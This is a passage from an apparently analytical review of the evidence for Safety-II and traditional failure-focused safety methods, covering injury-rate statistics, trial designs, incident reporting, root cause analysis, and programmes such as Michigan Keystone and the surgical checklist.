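Injury figures pooled across a company's thousands of workers are also less precise than they look. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which American companies have used for nearly 50 years. It is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work, per 200,000 hours worked, or about 100 full-time employees for a year. The rate gives a cut that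 needs four stitches the same weight as a death and leaves out near misses, including those that could have killed someone.

In one example, a company has seven recordable injuries in 980,000 hours and reports a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.95. A larger company with 24 injuries in six million hours reports a rate of 0.8, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. The difference could easily be due to chance, though a client choosing a contractor might prefer the larger company because of it.

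Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths, and concluded that the rate was 96 to 98 percent random, meaning that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials. This does not mean that nearly all injuries are unpreventable. Even if a company halved its true injury rate, most of the variation from month to month might still be chance.

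They advise companies not to use the rate to measure the effect of a safety programme. The formula for ward-years implies that a company with one injury per 200,000 hours would need about 30 million hours of records from before the programme, and as many from after it, to detect a 30 percent fall. A company with 5,000 employees would need three years to collect each set of records, and its managers, equipment and type of work may change in that time. This is a good reason to distrust a single company's before-and-after figures, including a flat rate offered as proof that Safety Differently failed. Researchers who compare many similar companies can collect enough hours much sooner, so studies should be larger but still use injuries as an outcome.

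### Programmes that start after a bad year

Organisations tend to act when their figures look worst, as Wishaw General Hospital did. Because of regression to the mean, their figures would then tend to improve the next year even without an intervention.

Regression to the mean can produce a large apparent improvement. If 100 equally safe wards average two serious falls a year, about five wards will have five or more falls in a given year by chance. If managers introduce a new scheme on those wards, they will probably record a drop of about 60 percent or more the next year, even if the scheme has no effect.

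Forster (2014), in *Evaluating road safety schemes*, describes the same problem with speed cameras, which councils often put where there have been many crashes. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) found some evidence of the effect in its study of 50 mobile camera sites in North Yorkshire and York.

Transport Scotland recommends correcting for regression to the mean with the empirical Bayes method. Analysts use a site's traffic, length and design to predict how many accidents it should have, then take a weighted average of the prediction and the actual count. If a site has five accidents in a year when the model predicts two, and the prediction gets two-thirds of the weight, the estimate of the site's true rate is (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 5) = 3. Three accidents in the year after a camera is installed would then mean the camera had no effect, although the raw count fell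 by 40 percent.

Hospitals could make similar predictions from their patients' ages and illnesses. A simpler method is to pick twice as many troubled wards as the scheme can serve and choose at random which get it first. Any improvement due to chance should then be equal in both groups.

A comparison group also accounts for long-term trends, which the weighted average does not. In 2014 London's transport authority announced that deaths and serious injuries had fallen by an average of 58 percent at its camera sites. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards* points out that they had fallen by the same percentage across London.

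### When trust changes the count

Many Safety-II programmes aim to make staff more willing to talk about problems. If they succeed, staff will probably report more incidents. Mersey Care's evaluators interpreted a rise in reported events this way. The number of reports is the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that staff report, and a programme can change both.

| | Harmful events | Share reported | Reports |
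|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Care becomes safer and staff become more open | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Care stays the same and staff become more open | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Care becomes more dangerous and staff keep quiet | 120 | 30% | 36 |

In this example, reports rise by a fifth when harm falls by a fifth, and reports fall only when care gets worse. An evaluator who sees only the last column cannot tell these cases apart. Evaluators may also be tempted to treat a rise in reports as a sign of greater openness and a fall as a sign of greater safety, and then no result could count against the programme. They can avoid this by stating beforehand which result would count as a failure.

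Injury rates in industry have the same weakness. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists underreporting and case management, such as finding light duties for an injured worker, among the problems with the recordable injury rate.

The best remedy is to choose outcomes that do not depend on whether staff feel safe reporting them, such as deaths or laboratory-confirmed infections. Researchers can also ask outside clinicians to read a random sample of patients' notes for signs of harm, without telling them which wards had the programme. Staff reports are still useful for measuring openness.

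### An intervention with no fixed contents

Safety-II is harder to test than a drug because it is less clear what the intervention consists of. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper quotes Hollnagel and a co-author describing Safety-II as a new perspective and not a new practice, and cites supporters of related programmes who also deny that theirs is a process or a tool. Cooper argues that companies therefore fall back on familiar Safety-I methods, and that nobody can tell whether any improvement comes from those methods or from the new ideas.

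That is less true of schemes with definite steps, such as Learning from Excellence. But these also change in use. The Swedish neonatal unit, for example, cut its Green Line meetings from daily to twice a week. Göras, Ersson and colleagues, in *Process Evaluation of a Structured Method*, note that researchers once saw such changes as a threat to a study but now consider them vital for fitting a complex intervention to real workplaces. The intervention's core is supposed to stay the same.

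Safety-II's supporters have a particular reason to let sites change an intervention, since they believe good work depends on adjusting to circumstances. This makes any disappointing result easy for them to explain, because they can say either that the site followed the plan too rigidly or that it changed the plan and so wasn't doing Safety-II.

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that researchers address this difficulty by setting out a logic model, the chain of steps by which they expect an intervention to work. For a display of patient numbers in an emergency department, staff might notice a build-up sooner, move colleagues to the bottleneck sooner, and so shorten the wait for very ill patients. Researchers can measure each step. If nobody looks at the display, the problem is practical. If staff look at it and move colleagues promptly but patients wait as long as before, that is evidence against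 the theory.

The same article shows how easily a programme's success can be credited to Safety-II. Verhagen and colleagues reinterpret several well-known safety programmes, including the surgical safety checklist and a Michigan project to prevent catheter infections. Although the surgical checklist looks like a Safety-I tool, they suggest that it may also help a surgical team anticipate problems. In Michigan, teams had to redesign their daily practices or adapt the checklist to their own units, and Verhagen and colleagues suggest that this brought work-as-imagined closer to work-as-done. Both readings are plausible, but by the same reasoning almost any successful programme could count as evidence for Safety-II, unless a study changes only the supposed Safety-II ingredient.

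### Few units, and evaluators with a stake

Many of the studies compare very few workplaces. In the Norwegian study of Learning from Excellence, one unit had the scheme and one did not. Even if the researchers had assigned the scheme by coin toss, there would have been a 50 percent chance of it going to the unit that was going to improve more anyway.

There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight wards get a scheme. If the scheme had no effect, the chance that all four would do better than all the others, or all four worse, would be 2 in 70, or about 3 percent, compared with 10 percent for the six wards in Dallas. A trial analyzed this way therefore needs at least four wards per group to reach the usual 5 percent threshold, and with four it does so only if every ward with the scheme does better than every ward without it.

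The evaluators are often the people who developed or promoted the scheme. They may be the only ones willing to test it, and they know how to run it well, but they also choose the outcomes and write up the results. They can reassure readers by registering their main outcome in advance and giving the analysis to someone who does not know which wards had the scheme.

Part of the problem is how safety researchers work. Rae and colleagues write that safety scientists "have stopped competing empirically" and that theorists argue through keynotes and editorials instead. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that safety researchers have traditionally used designs poorly suited to measuring effectiveness. They think health care may have a stronger tradition of testing interventions, which would make hospitals a good place to start.

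### Is harm the right thing to count?

Verhagen and colleagues nevertheless find it "paradoxical" to judge Safety-II by rates of adverse events or compliance with protocols, which they regard as Safety-I measures. They argue that if the aim is to strengthen abilities such as learning and responding, researchers should assess those abilities. They suggest borrowing from education, where assessors often judge a trainee's competence from a portfolio of work. Ward staff could similarly record problems they noticed and what they learned from them. Verhagen and colleagues also mention the "change laboratory", in which staff reflect on their work together and look for ways to improve it.

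A related argument is that the best safety work prevents problems, which leaves no events to count. Braithwaite, Churruca and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient health care performance in the real world*, describe eight cases under the subtitle "fixing problems that never happened". In one, a 2011 riot by hockey fans in Vancouver brought more than 100 injured people to an emergency department within four hours. Nurses set up a station outside to wash off tear gas before it got into the building, and treated minor injuries in the courtyard. In another, a 2012 blizzard in Stockholm cut off 48 patients receiving palliative care at home. Staff postponed less urgent work, and nurses drove out in pairs to get through the snow.

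If a department prevents a patient's death during a blizzard, no incident report will record it. A year without a riot or a blizzard also reveals little about how well a department would cope with one, so two departments with similar harm figures in a quiet year may not be equally well prepared.

Braithwaite and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate resilient performance, and took them from a series of books that Braithwaite co-edited. The cases show that staff can adapt impressively, but not whether a hospital can increase this adaptation or how often it fails.

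Researchers can also measure prevention without identifying each prevented problem. For example, they can compare measles cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated children without knowing which vaccinated children would otherwise have caught it. Similarly, a group of wards that is better at stopping problems early should have less harm over time than a comparison group. If its harm, waiting times and performance in a crisis never differ from those of other wards, researchers cannot tell whether it has any extra capacity.

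Safety-II holds that staff adjust all the time in ordinary work, so their capacity to adjust should affect everyday results. Supporters could answer that this capacity is held in reserve for disasters. That defence is reasonable for a riot plan, but it fits poorly with an ability that staff use every day.

One of Braithwaite's own cases shows why evaluations need to measure harm. Japanese safety guidance discouraged wards from stocking concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill if someone injects it too quickly. In a survey, 170 of 400 hospitals still kept it in patient care areas, and doctors at one hospital explained that some heart patients need it urgently. Some staff elsewhere drew a concentrated dose from syringes meant for dilution. Braithwaite and colleagues present these workarounds as resilient, but acknowledge that they bring back some of the danger. Examples of clever adjustments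 can't show whether the workarounds save lives overall, because that depends on how many patients die from rapid injections and how many would die from delays.

Counting successes does not avoid the problem either, because it gives the same information as counting failures in a form that is harder to read. According to *The Emperor has no clothes*, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died of injuries in 2019. That is a success rate of 99.996 percent, and if twice as many had died, it would still have been 99.991 percent.

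Other measures might still help if researchers check them against harm. *The Emperor has no clothes* reports that Australian construction companies have used positive performance indicators since 1994, but that researchers have rarely found reliable links between these indicators and safety outcomes. Erkal and Hallowell, who criticize the recordable injury rate, propose another measure in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (2023). Observers would look for hazards with enough energy to kill or seriously injure someone, such as a suspended load, and check whether each has an adequate control. In *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), an ASSP podcast for safety professionals, Erkal also recommends a balanced scorecard.

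The share of hazards that have a control is a process measure rather than a safety outcome, but it gives researchers far more to count. Detecting a rise in that share from 70 to 80 percent takes about 290 hazards in each group, if the observations are independent, and observers on a few large sites could find that many in weeks.

Simulation would suit Safety-II's aims better. In another of Braithwaite's cases, an American hospital ran simulated emergencies before it opened and found 37 hidden threats to safety. Researchers could run the same unexpected emergency in wards with and without a Safety-II scheme. Assessors who don't know which wards have the scheme could record how quickly each team gives the right treatment. That would test the capacity to cope without waiting for a real emergency. Researchers would then need to show that teams that do well in simulations also harm fewer real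 patients.

### A Swedish trial with staggered starts

Better designs are already in use. Lohela-Karlsson, Ersson and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness- and cost effectiveness of a structured method*, set out the plan for a randomised trial in hospital units in two Swedish regions. The method they are testing, SIOHPS, covers the safety of both staff and patients and draws on both Safety-I and Safety-II. It has three parts:

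- Managers and other key people attend a two-hour course, and the rest of the staff a 45-minute version.
- At the end of a shift, staff spend about ten minutes discussing what went well, what went badly and what they learned. They also rate the shift green, yellow or red, once for their own safety and once for patients'.
- Managers review the results at least once a month and tell staff what they found.

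The trial uses a stepped-wedge design. All the units begin with their usual routines, then groups of at least four adopt the method at four-month intervals, in a largely random order.

| | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | Months 9–12 | Months 13–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Usual routine | SIOHPS | SIOHPS | SIOHPS |
| Group B | Usual routine | Usual routine | SIOHPS | SIOHPS |
| Group C | Usual routine | Usual routine | Usual routine | SIOHPS |

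Researchers can compare each unit with its own past and with units that have not yet started. If a flu outbreak raises sick leave everywhere in month 6, it will also rise in groups B and C, so researchers can subtract the outbreak's effect. Because every unit eventually gets the method, managers are more willing to take part than if half of them might get nothing. However, once group C starts, researchers have no units without the method left for comparison.

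This is a much stronger design than most earlier studies of Safety-II used, but it has weaknesses. The team based the size of the trial on sick leave alone. They calculated that 12 units with an average of 30 staff each would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent change. That is a large change to expect from a short course, a ten-minute discussion and a monthly review. They also assumed that differences between units accounted for only 1 percent of the variation in sick leave. In an ordinary two-group trial, Rutterford and colleagues' formula would then multiply the number of staff needed by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.29. If the true figure were 5 percent, the multiplier would be 2.45.

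The other main outcome is the share of patients who return to hospital within 30 days. The team will call the method effective only if both main outcomes improve, but gives no calculation of whether the trial is large enough to detect a change in readmissions. Patients also return for many reasons besides unsafe care. Patient safety itself is a secondary outcome, measured by asking staff to grade their unit from "failing" to "excellent".

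The order in which units started was not entirely random either. Managers with strong arguments could ask for a particular starting time, and the team sometimes assigned a unit to a specific group or ruled out one of the three groups for it. If units expecting a difficult reorganisation asked to start late, their sick leave might rise while they were still in the comparison group, making the method look better than it was. Bias could also arise because staff know when their unit has started, and because the researchers who developed the method also teach it and run the trial. To limit bias, the team registered the trial and arranged for the analyst of the main outcomes not to know which group each unit was in.

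The method combines Safety-I and Safety-II, so a good result would not show whether discussing success had contributed. Göras and colleagues, who are studying how the 13 participating units use the method, expected to finish collecting data in February 2026 and publish results later that year. The project's Uppsala University web page, *SIOHPS*, gives an end date of 31 December 2026 but no results.

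Researchers have also designed stepped-wedge trials to detect changes in actual harm. *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure* describes a trial of a device for detecting high blood pressure and shock in pregnancy. A computer chose the order in which sites would start using the device, and the sites learned their starting dates only two months ahead. The statistician calculated that the trial would need 6,300 harmful outcomes for a 99 percent chance of detecting a fall in their rate from 1 percent to 0.75 percent of deliveries.

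### What a trial of a Safety-II tool could look like

A trial of learning from ordinary work would need fewer events if it were designed to detect a larger effect. Suppose that 32 hospital wards already hold a ten-minute meeting twice a week about incidents and risks. After six months, eight wards chosen at random switch to asking what was difficult on recent shifts and how staff dealt with it. Another eight wards switch every six months until all 32 have switched, so the trial lasts two and a half years. Every ward spends the same time in meetings throughout, so the trial would test the effect of the new questions, separately from any benefit of meeting.

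The main outcome could be episodes of dangerously low blood sugar in patients on insulin. Staff have to coordinate insulin with meals, tests and operations that often run late, so these patients depend on the kind of adjustment that Safety-II is about. Networked glucose meters can record the episodes even if no one files a report. The researchers would also have to count the glucose tests, because a ward that tests more often will find more episodes.

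If each ward has ten episodes a year, and wards differ as much as in the earlier example (k = 0.25), the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall. With only two episodes per ward a year, it would need more than 130 wards to have the same chance. A trial of the same length in which half the wards never changed their questions would also need about 32 wards, so the staggered start doesn't make the trial smaller. Its advantage is that every ward eventually gets the new meeting.

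The researchers should keep the two new questions the same in every ward and let wards decide everything else, such as who leads the meeting and when. They should also record each change a ward makes because of the meetings. If wards make many changes and low blood sugar is as common as before, staff are probably learning things that don't help prevent it. If wards make hardly any changes, the meeting isn't producing lessons that anyone can use, which was the complaint in the Swedish neonatal unit.

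## What failure-focused methods have achieved, and whether to replace them

Supporters of Safety-II could fairly point out that two of the methods they criticise, incident reporting and root cause analysis, have not passed trials this demanding. These are the two main ways hospitals learn from failure. Some measures against specific harms, such as catheter infections, have a much better record.

### Many incident reports, few proven benefits

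Staff in England sent 612,414 incident reports to the national system between October 2011 and March 2012. About 1 percent described severe harm or death. In *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) cite an estimate that the system cost as much as employing 1,184 NHS staff full-time to fill in forms. They reviewed 43 studies to find out what hospitals gain from incident reporting.

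Eight of the studies compared reporting with other ways of finding problems, and reports often missed serious events. At one English hospital, researchers who read patients' records found unplanned transfers to intensive care and unplanned returns to the operating theatre, none of which staff had reported. Reporting worked better in an Australian intensive care unit where senior clinicians discussed incidents on ward rounds. Staff there reported more preventable incidents than researchers found in the records, and reporting took less work. For medication errors, watching nurses give the drugs was the most accurate method. This gives some support to observing ordinary work, although the observers were looking for errors.

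The other 35 studies examined what hospitals changed because of the reports. Hospitals often corrected a particular problem, for example by relabelling syringes, but rarely changed the management decisions behind it. Few studies showed that patients were safer. One study reported an improvement at a secure psychiatric hospital in Wales, where managers used incident reports to find when violence and self-harm peaked. They made staffing more flexible and started treatment groups, and reported incidents fell significantly over two years. The fall is weak evidence of improved safety because staff may have reported less, but the case shows how incident reports, taken together, can reveal a pattern that observers on a quiet shift would miss.

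Stavropoulou and colleagues chose studies for relevance and did not screen them for quality, so even these modest benefits may be overstated. They think reporting would work better if clinical teams ran it and agreed on what counts as an incident.

### Root cause analysis and its weak remedies

Most health systems require root cause analysis after a serious incident, according to *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety*, a systematic review of 21 studies, describes the method as useful for identifying causes, "but not for implementing effective measures to prevent their recurrence" (quoted in TapRooT's *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?*). *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten retrospective studies from the US Department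 of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system.

Part of the problem is what investigators recommend. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* describes research by Kellogg and colleagues in which the most common recommendations were training and reinforcing existing policy. Safety specialists usually rank remedies by how little they depend on people's behaviour:

- **Elimination or substitution:** remove the hazard, or replace it with something safer.
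- **Design controls:** separate people from the hazard, for instance with a physical barrier.
- **Administrative controls:** train people, remind them or rewrite the policy.

England's move to PSIRF let researchers see whether a different kind of investigation leads to stronger remedies. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared reports from one mental health trust: seven root cause analyses from the year to January 2023 and seven of the new systems-based investigations from the year to January 2025.

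| | Root cause analysis | Systems-based investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score (out of 2) | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Recommendations | 57 | 136 |
| Administrative controls | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Design controls | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Elimination or substitution | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

Investigators using the new framework involved families more and paid more attention to the whole system. However, the scoring tool gives credit for practices included in that framework, so the higher scores partly show that investigators followed their instructions. Under both approaches, investigators most often recommended reminding staff of a policy or standard.

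The seven new reports contained 15 stronger remedies and the seven old ones contained ten, because the new investigators made more than twice as many recommendations. But the trust completed 28 root cause analyses in the earlier year and only seven systems-based investigations in the later one. If the seven root cause analyses in the sample were typical, all 28 would have contained about 40 stronger remedies. The new investigations also all concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the old ones included a medication error, which may be easier to prevent by redesigning equipment.

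### What works against accidents at work

Research on workplace injuries suggests that the type of remedy matters a great deal. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions. Of these studies, 16 were randomised trials, 30 were controlled before-and-after studies, and 54 tracked results over time. Safety Differently has far less controlled evidence. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality.

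| Type of measure | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Engineering controls | The most effective, especially if workers do not have to decide to use them |
| Several measures combined | Moderate to strong effects, particularly with engineering controls |
| Laws and regulations | Some benefit, but smaller |
| Enforcement | More consistent than legislation, but with small effects |
| Work on safety climate, such as leadership training | Modest effects over a short period |
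| Safety training or general coaching | Less effective, and training did not work on its own |
| Physical training | No effect on accidents |

A saw that stops when someone opens its guard protects even a worker who is tired, new or in a hurry, while a training course protects only people who remember it and have time to follow it. This supports a common complaint among Safety-II's supporters that managers respond to accidents with retraining and reminders. But it fits less well with the idea that safety comes mainly from people's adjustments, because the best measures work even when people don't adjust.

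Dyreborg and colleagues also found that interventions worked better when they were based on firm evidence about what causes a particular kind of injury. Less effective programmes often tried to prevent all injuries at once through general measures such as training. Finding the causes of an injury requires studying injuries, although observing ordinary work may help in designing the solution.

The review cannot settle the argument over Safety Differently because its search ended in July 2015. It found that laws prevent some accidents, but this doesn't show that a company's own additional rules, like those dropped in the Woolworths trial, also prevent accidents.

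### The Michigan Keystone project

The best-known success against a specific harm in hospitals is the Keystone project in Michigan. It aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors insert into a large vein. The project promoted five practices:

- wash hands
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine
- use full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes, while inserting the line
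- preferably use the vein under the collarbone
- remove lines that the patient no longer needs

*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports data from 103 intensive care units. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a drop of 82 percent. A US government summary, *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, gives the reduction as 66 percent, which comes from the researchers' statistical model.

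American Medical News (2007) reported that the units had reached "a rate of zero after only three months". This was the median rate, so at least half the units recorded no infections in that quarter. The average unit had about 570 catheter-days in three months. Even at the later rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, such a unit would average only 0.8 infections per quarter, and about 45 percent of such units would record none by chance. The fall in the average rate is therefore better evidence of improvement than the median of zero.

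The study had no comparison group. Peter Pronovost, who led it, told American Medical News that greater attention to the problem, rather than the specific practices, might explain the result. The follow-up, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, was also observational.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) summarises the controlled studies that other researchers then ran. Deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the surrounding region, although the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant. A cluster randomised trial outside Michigan provided better evidence, finding that infections were already falling but fell faster at hospitals that used the programme. No Safety-II intervention covered so far has comparable evidence of reducing harm.

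### Why England could not reproduce the result

From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat Keystone with a programme called Matching Michigan, which more than 200 intensive care units joined in stages. By the end, adult units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as in Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* puts the fall at 60 percent, which implies a starting rate of about 3.7, though units varied widely in how they detected and reported infections.

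Because the units joined the programme in stages, researchers could compare those taking part with those still waiting. Infections were falling equally fast in both groups, although a before-and-after study would have made the programme look successful. Infections acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling at the same rate.

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
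|---|---|---|
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.7 → 1.4 | About 3.7 → 1.48 |
| Were the five practices new to staff? | The checklist of them was | No, similar sets had been national policy since 2007 |
| Who counted infections? | Infection control staff from outside the unit | Each unit chose its own method |
| Meetings | Workshops for all units every six months | Two training events for each group of units |
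| Who led it? | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |

Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 19 English units for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17 units in the Matching Michigan programme, one transformed its practices, five strengthened work they were already doing and 11 changed little. Many staff saw the programme as another government order, and some feared that managers would use their infection figures against them.

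Units waiting to join the English programme had already heard about the five practices for years, so the comparison measured what the programme added, not whether the practices work. Keystone could still help a lot in a hospital where staff often insert lines without full sterile barriers, but another round of training may achieve very little where staff already follow most of the practices well.

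### The surgical safety checklist

The surgical safety checklist has a similarly uneven record. The surgical team stops at set points before and after an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether antibiotics have been given. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared outcomes for about 7,700 patients treated before or after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent. The study had no comparison hospitals.

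*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could be chance. The confidence interval ran from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase, so the study rules out an effect close to the near-halving in the original eight hospitals. Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without really talking to each other.

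A Norwegian stepped-wedge trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) tested the WHO surgical checklist in two hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist probably prevents some complications where teams use it properly, but it is much less certain that ordering every hospital to adopt it saves lives.

### Evidence from other hospital programmes

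Zegers, Hesselink and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence-Based Interventions to Reduce Adverse Events in Hospitals*, brought together 60 systematic reviews. They accepted only trials, controlled before-and-after studies and studies that tracked results over time, and they required figures for harm to patients. By that standard, they would have excluded nearly everything in Birkeli's review of Safety-II tools. They found statistically significant pooled effects for 14 interventions, including:

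- exercise, and programmes combining several measures, to prevent falls
- pharmacists' involvement to prevent harm from drugs
- teams that respond rapidly to deteriorating patients, to prevent cardiac arrests and deaths
- checklists, reminders and sets of recommended practices to prevent infections
- programmes combining several measures to prevent delirium

Even so, Zegers and colleagues called the evidence weak, because 82 percent of the significant effects were each based on five or fewer studies. The successful measures on the list also vary widely. Exercise classes that prevent falls draw little on any theory of accidents, and checklists help prevent some infections even though they are administrative controls.

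In a review that pooled before-and-after studies of programmes applying a "systems approach", the odds of a poor outcome for patients were about half as high after the programmes. But 28 of the 35 studies in the review had no comparison group over the same period, and the results varied widely. The programmes ranged from Lean, a method from manufacturing, to ideas about complex adaptive systems, which Safety-II also uses, so the pooled result is not evidence for either Safety-II or failure-focused methods over the other.

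Airlines and other hazardous industries manage safety through a safety management system, which covers leadership, reducing risks, monitoring and staff training. In *The implementation of Safety Management Systems in healthcare*, Zhelev, de Bell and colleagues (2025) looked for the same approach in the health services of Australia, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Only the Netherlands had based a patient safety programme on it. Some aspects of safety improved there, but results varied between and within hospitals, so methods that work in aviation evidently don't automatically work in hospitals.

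### Which theory gets the credit?

Verhagen and colleagues interpret several of the apparent Safety-I successes above in Safety-II terms. They credit part of Keystone's success to local changes in the checklist. They also reinterpret work on "failure to rescue", meaning deaths after a serious surgical complication. Hospitals have tried to prevent these deaths with briefings, emergency teams and scores that flag deteriorating patients. Verhagen and colleagues see these measures as support for successful rescues, since they help staff to monitor, anticipate and respond.

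Supporters of Safety-I could likewise claim Safety-II's successes as their own. Positive deviance led to faster treatment for heart attacks, but mostly through standard procedures. At Wishaw General Hospital, staff studied work-as-done and then made everyone use the same oxygen chart. These successes therefore can't show which theory is right.

Whichever interpretation of Keystone is right, the researchers chose a harm, counted it and used the count to judge whether they were succeeding. This is learning from failure, whatever else the teams did. It is still unclear why staff began to follow practices that many had neglected.

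In a theory developed after the Michigan project, Dixon-Woods and colleagues attribute its success to peer pressure, close links between units and a sense of taking part in a campaign. Matching Michigan created much less of this, yet English units reached almost the same infection rate. A close community of units therefore does not seem essential, although England's years of national pressure to reduce infections may have had the same effect. Nobody isolated the effect of letting staff adapt the checklist.

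Researchers could test that directly by randomly assigning intensive care units either to use a fixed checklist or to study their own work and redesign the checklist around it. Both groups would keep the five practices and get the same amount of training and feedback. If infections fell further in the units that redesigned their checklists, that would be evidence for the Safety-II interpretation. If infections fell equally in both groups, local redesign was probably not what made Keystone work, although it might still make the practices less burdensome for staff.

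### Do supporters of Safety-II want to replace Safety-I?

Hollnagel wants to combine Safety-II with Safety-I, not replace Safety-I. *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (Lawton, 2018) cites a personal communication in which Hollnagel said that people should try to understand an organisation's resilience but not expect to engineer it. If he is right, Safety-II could hardly replace methods meant to change how an organisation works.

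Dekker wants to replace more, including incident-based measures of safety and many company rules. But when someone gets hurt, managers using restorative just culture still examine what happened. Laing O'Rourke went further by having managers examine successes instead of failures.

Mannion and Braithwaite (2017), in *False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice*, argue for a major change of direction. They say that about one in ten hospital patients suffers harm and that this figure has not improved despite two decades of effort. In their view, hospitals are too complex for standard solutions imposed from above. They accept that work on catheter infections, surgical checklists and emergency teams has brought real gains, but see these as isolated examples.

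A flat overall rate of harm is a good reason for dissatisfaction, but it is weak evidence about any single method. Suppose catheter infections make up a twentieth of all harm and a hospital halves them. The share of patients harmed would fall from 10 percent to about 9.75 percent, and a review of 5,000 patients' records before and after could not detect the change. Patients may also have become older and sicker, or staff better at recording harm, which would hide progress. Even if the flat rate shows that Safety-I has failed overall, it is not evidence that Safety-II would do better.

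### Is Safety-I a straw man?

Leveson objects that Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it never existed. Engineers in hazardous industries try to remove hazards at the design stage, long before any accident happens. If Safety-I is a caricature, a comparison that favours Safety-II is weak evidence of its merit.

Lawton makes a similar point from inside health care, using an example from the railways. In the late 1980s, about one in 1,000 British shunters, who couple and uncouple trains, died at work each year. Lawton trained as a shunter to find out why they broke safety rules. They were mostly trying to get the job done despite radios that didn't work, curved sidings where they couldn't see the driver, and poles that made coupling difficult. This was a study of work-as-done, although nobody used that term for it. Lawton's supervisor was James Reason, one of the founders of the approach that Safety-II's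 supporters now criticise.

Lawton concludes that the theory was sound but hospitals applied it badly. They wrote new procedures and retrained staff when investigations had pointed to equipment, staffing or workload. The weak recommendations in root cause analyses fit this account. Verhagen and colleagues partly agree, noting that some Safety-I theories always stressed the wider system but hospitals paid it little attention in practice. Safety-I may therefore be a fairly good description of what many hospitals do after an incident, though a poor one of safety engineering.

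But Lawton's defence has the same weakness as the claim that a disappointing Safety-II project wasn't really Safety-II, because no result could count against the theory. A method that hospitals still regularly misuse after more than 20 years has a problem, even if its founders understood it perfectly.

Cooper argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* that the useful parts of Safety-II predate it and that what it adds is untested. Lawton's railway study supports the first claim. Supporters of Safety-II can reply to the second that incident reporting and root cause analysis also spread around the world without good evidence. That is a fair reply to anyone who defends those two methods, but it doesn't apply to Keystone or engineering controls.

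### Standard work and variable work

Verhagen and colleagues argue that different kinds of work need different methods, citing the safety researchers Charles Vincent and René Amalberti in support. Checklists and strict routines suit repetitive, predictable work, such as a common operation at a specialised clinic. When a patient has several illnesses and a large team of doctors, adding another barrier or form may make care more complicated and less safe. In such cases, Verhagen and colleagues suggest agreeing on the goal and letting staff decide how to reach it. Amalberti and Vincent caution against relying too much on that freedom in the title of their 2020 article, *Managing risk in hazardous conditions: improvisation is not enough*.

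The distinction is sensible, but nobody in these studies tested whether hospitals do better when they match the method to the work. It is also hard to apply to whole departments, because most jobs contain both kinds of work. Keystone's five practices, for example, include cleaning the skin before inserting a central line, which should happen the same way every time, and deciding whether a patient still needs the line, which staff have to judge again each day. A manager who had to label the whole task "standard" or "variable" would get part of it wrong.

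Judging each method separately avoids this problem. The evidence gives hospitals little reason to abandon proven measures against infections, and factories little reason to remove machine guards. It gives them more reason to cut back on long investigations that end in a reminder to follow the policy. Some of that time could go to observing ordinary work, which is how researchers found the most medication errors. Hospitals would still need a way to learn about new dangers that staff may notice first, such as a faulty pump.

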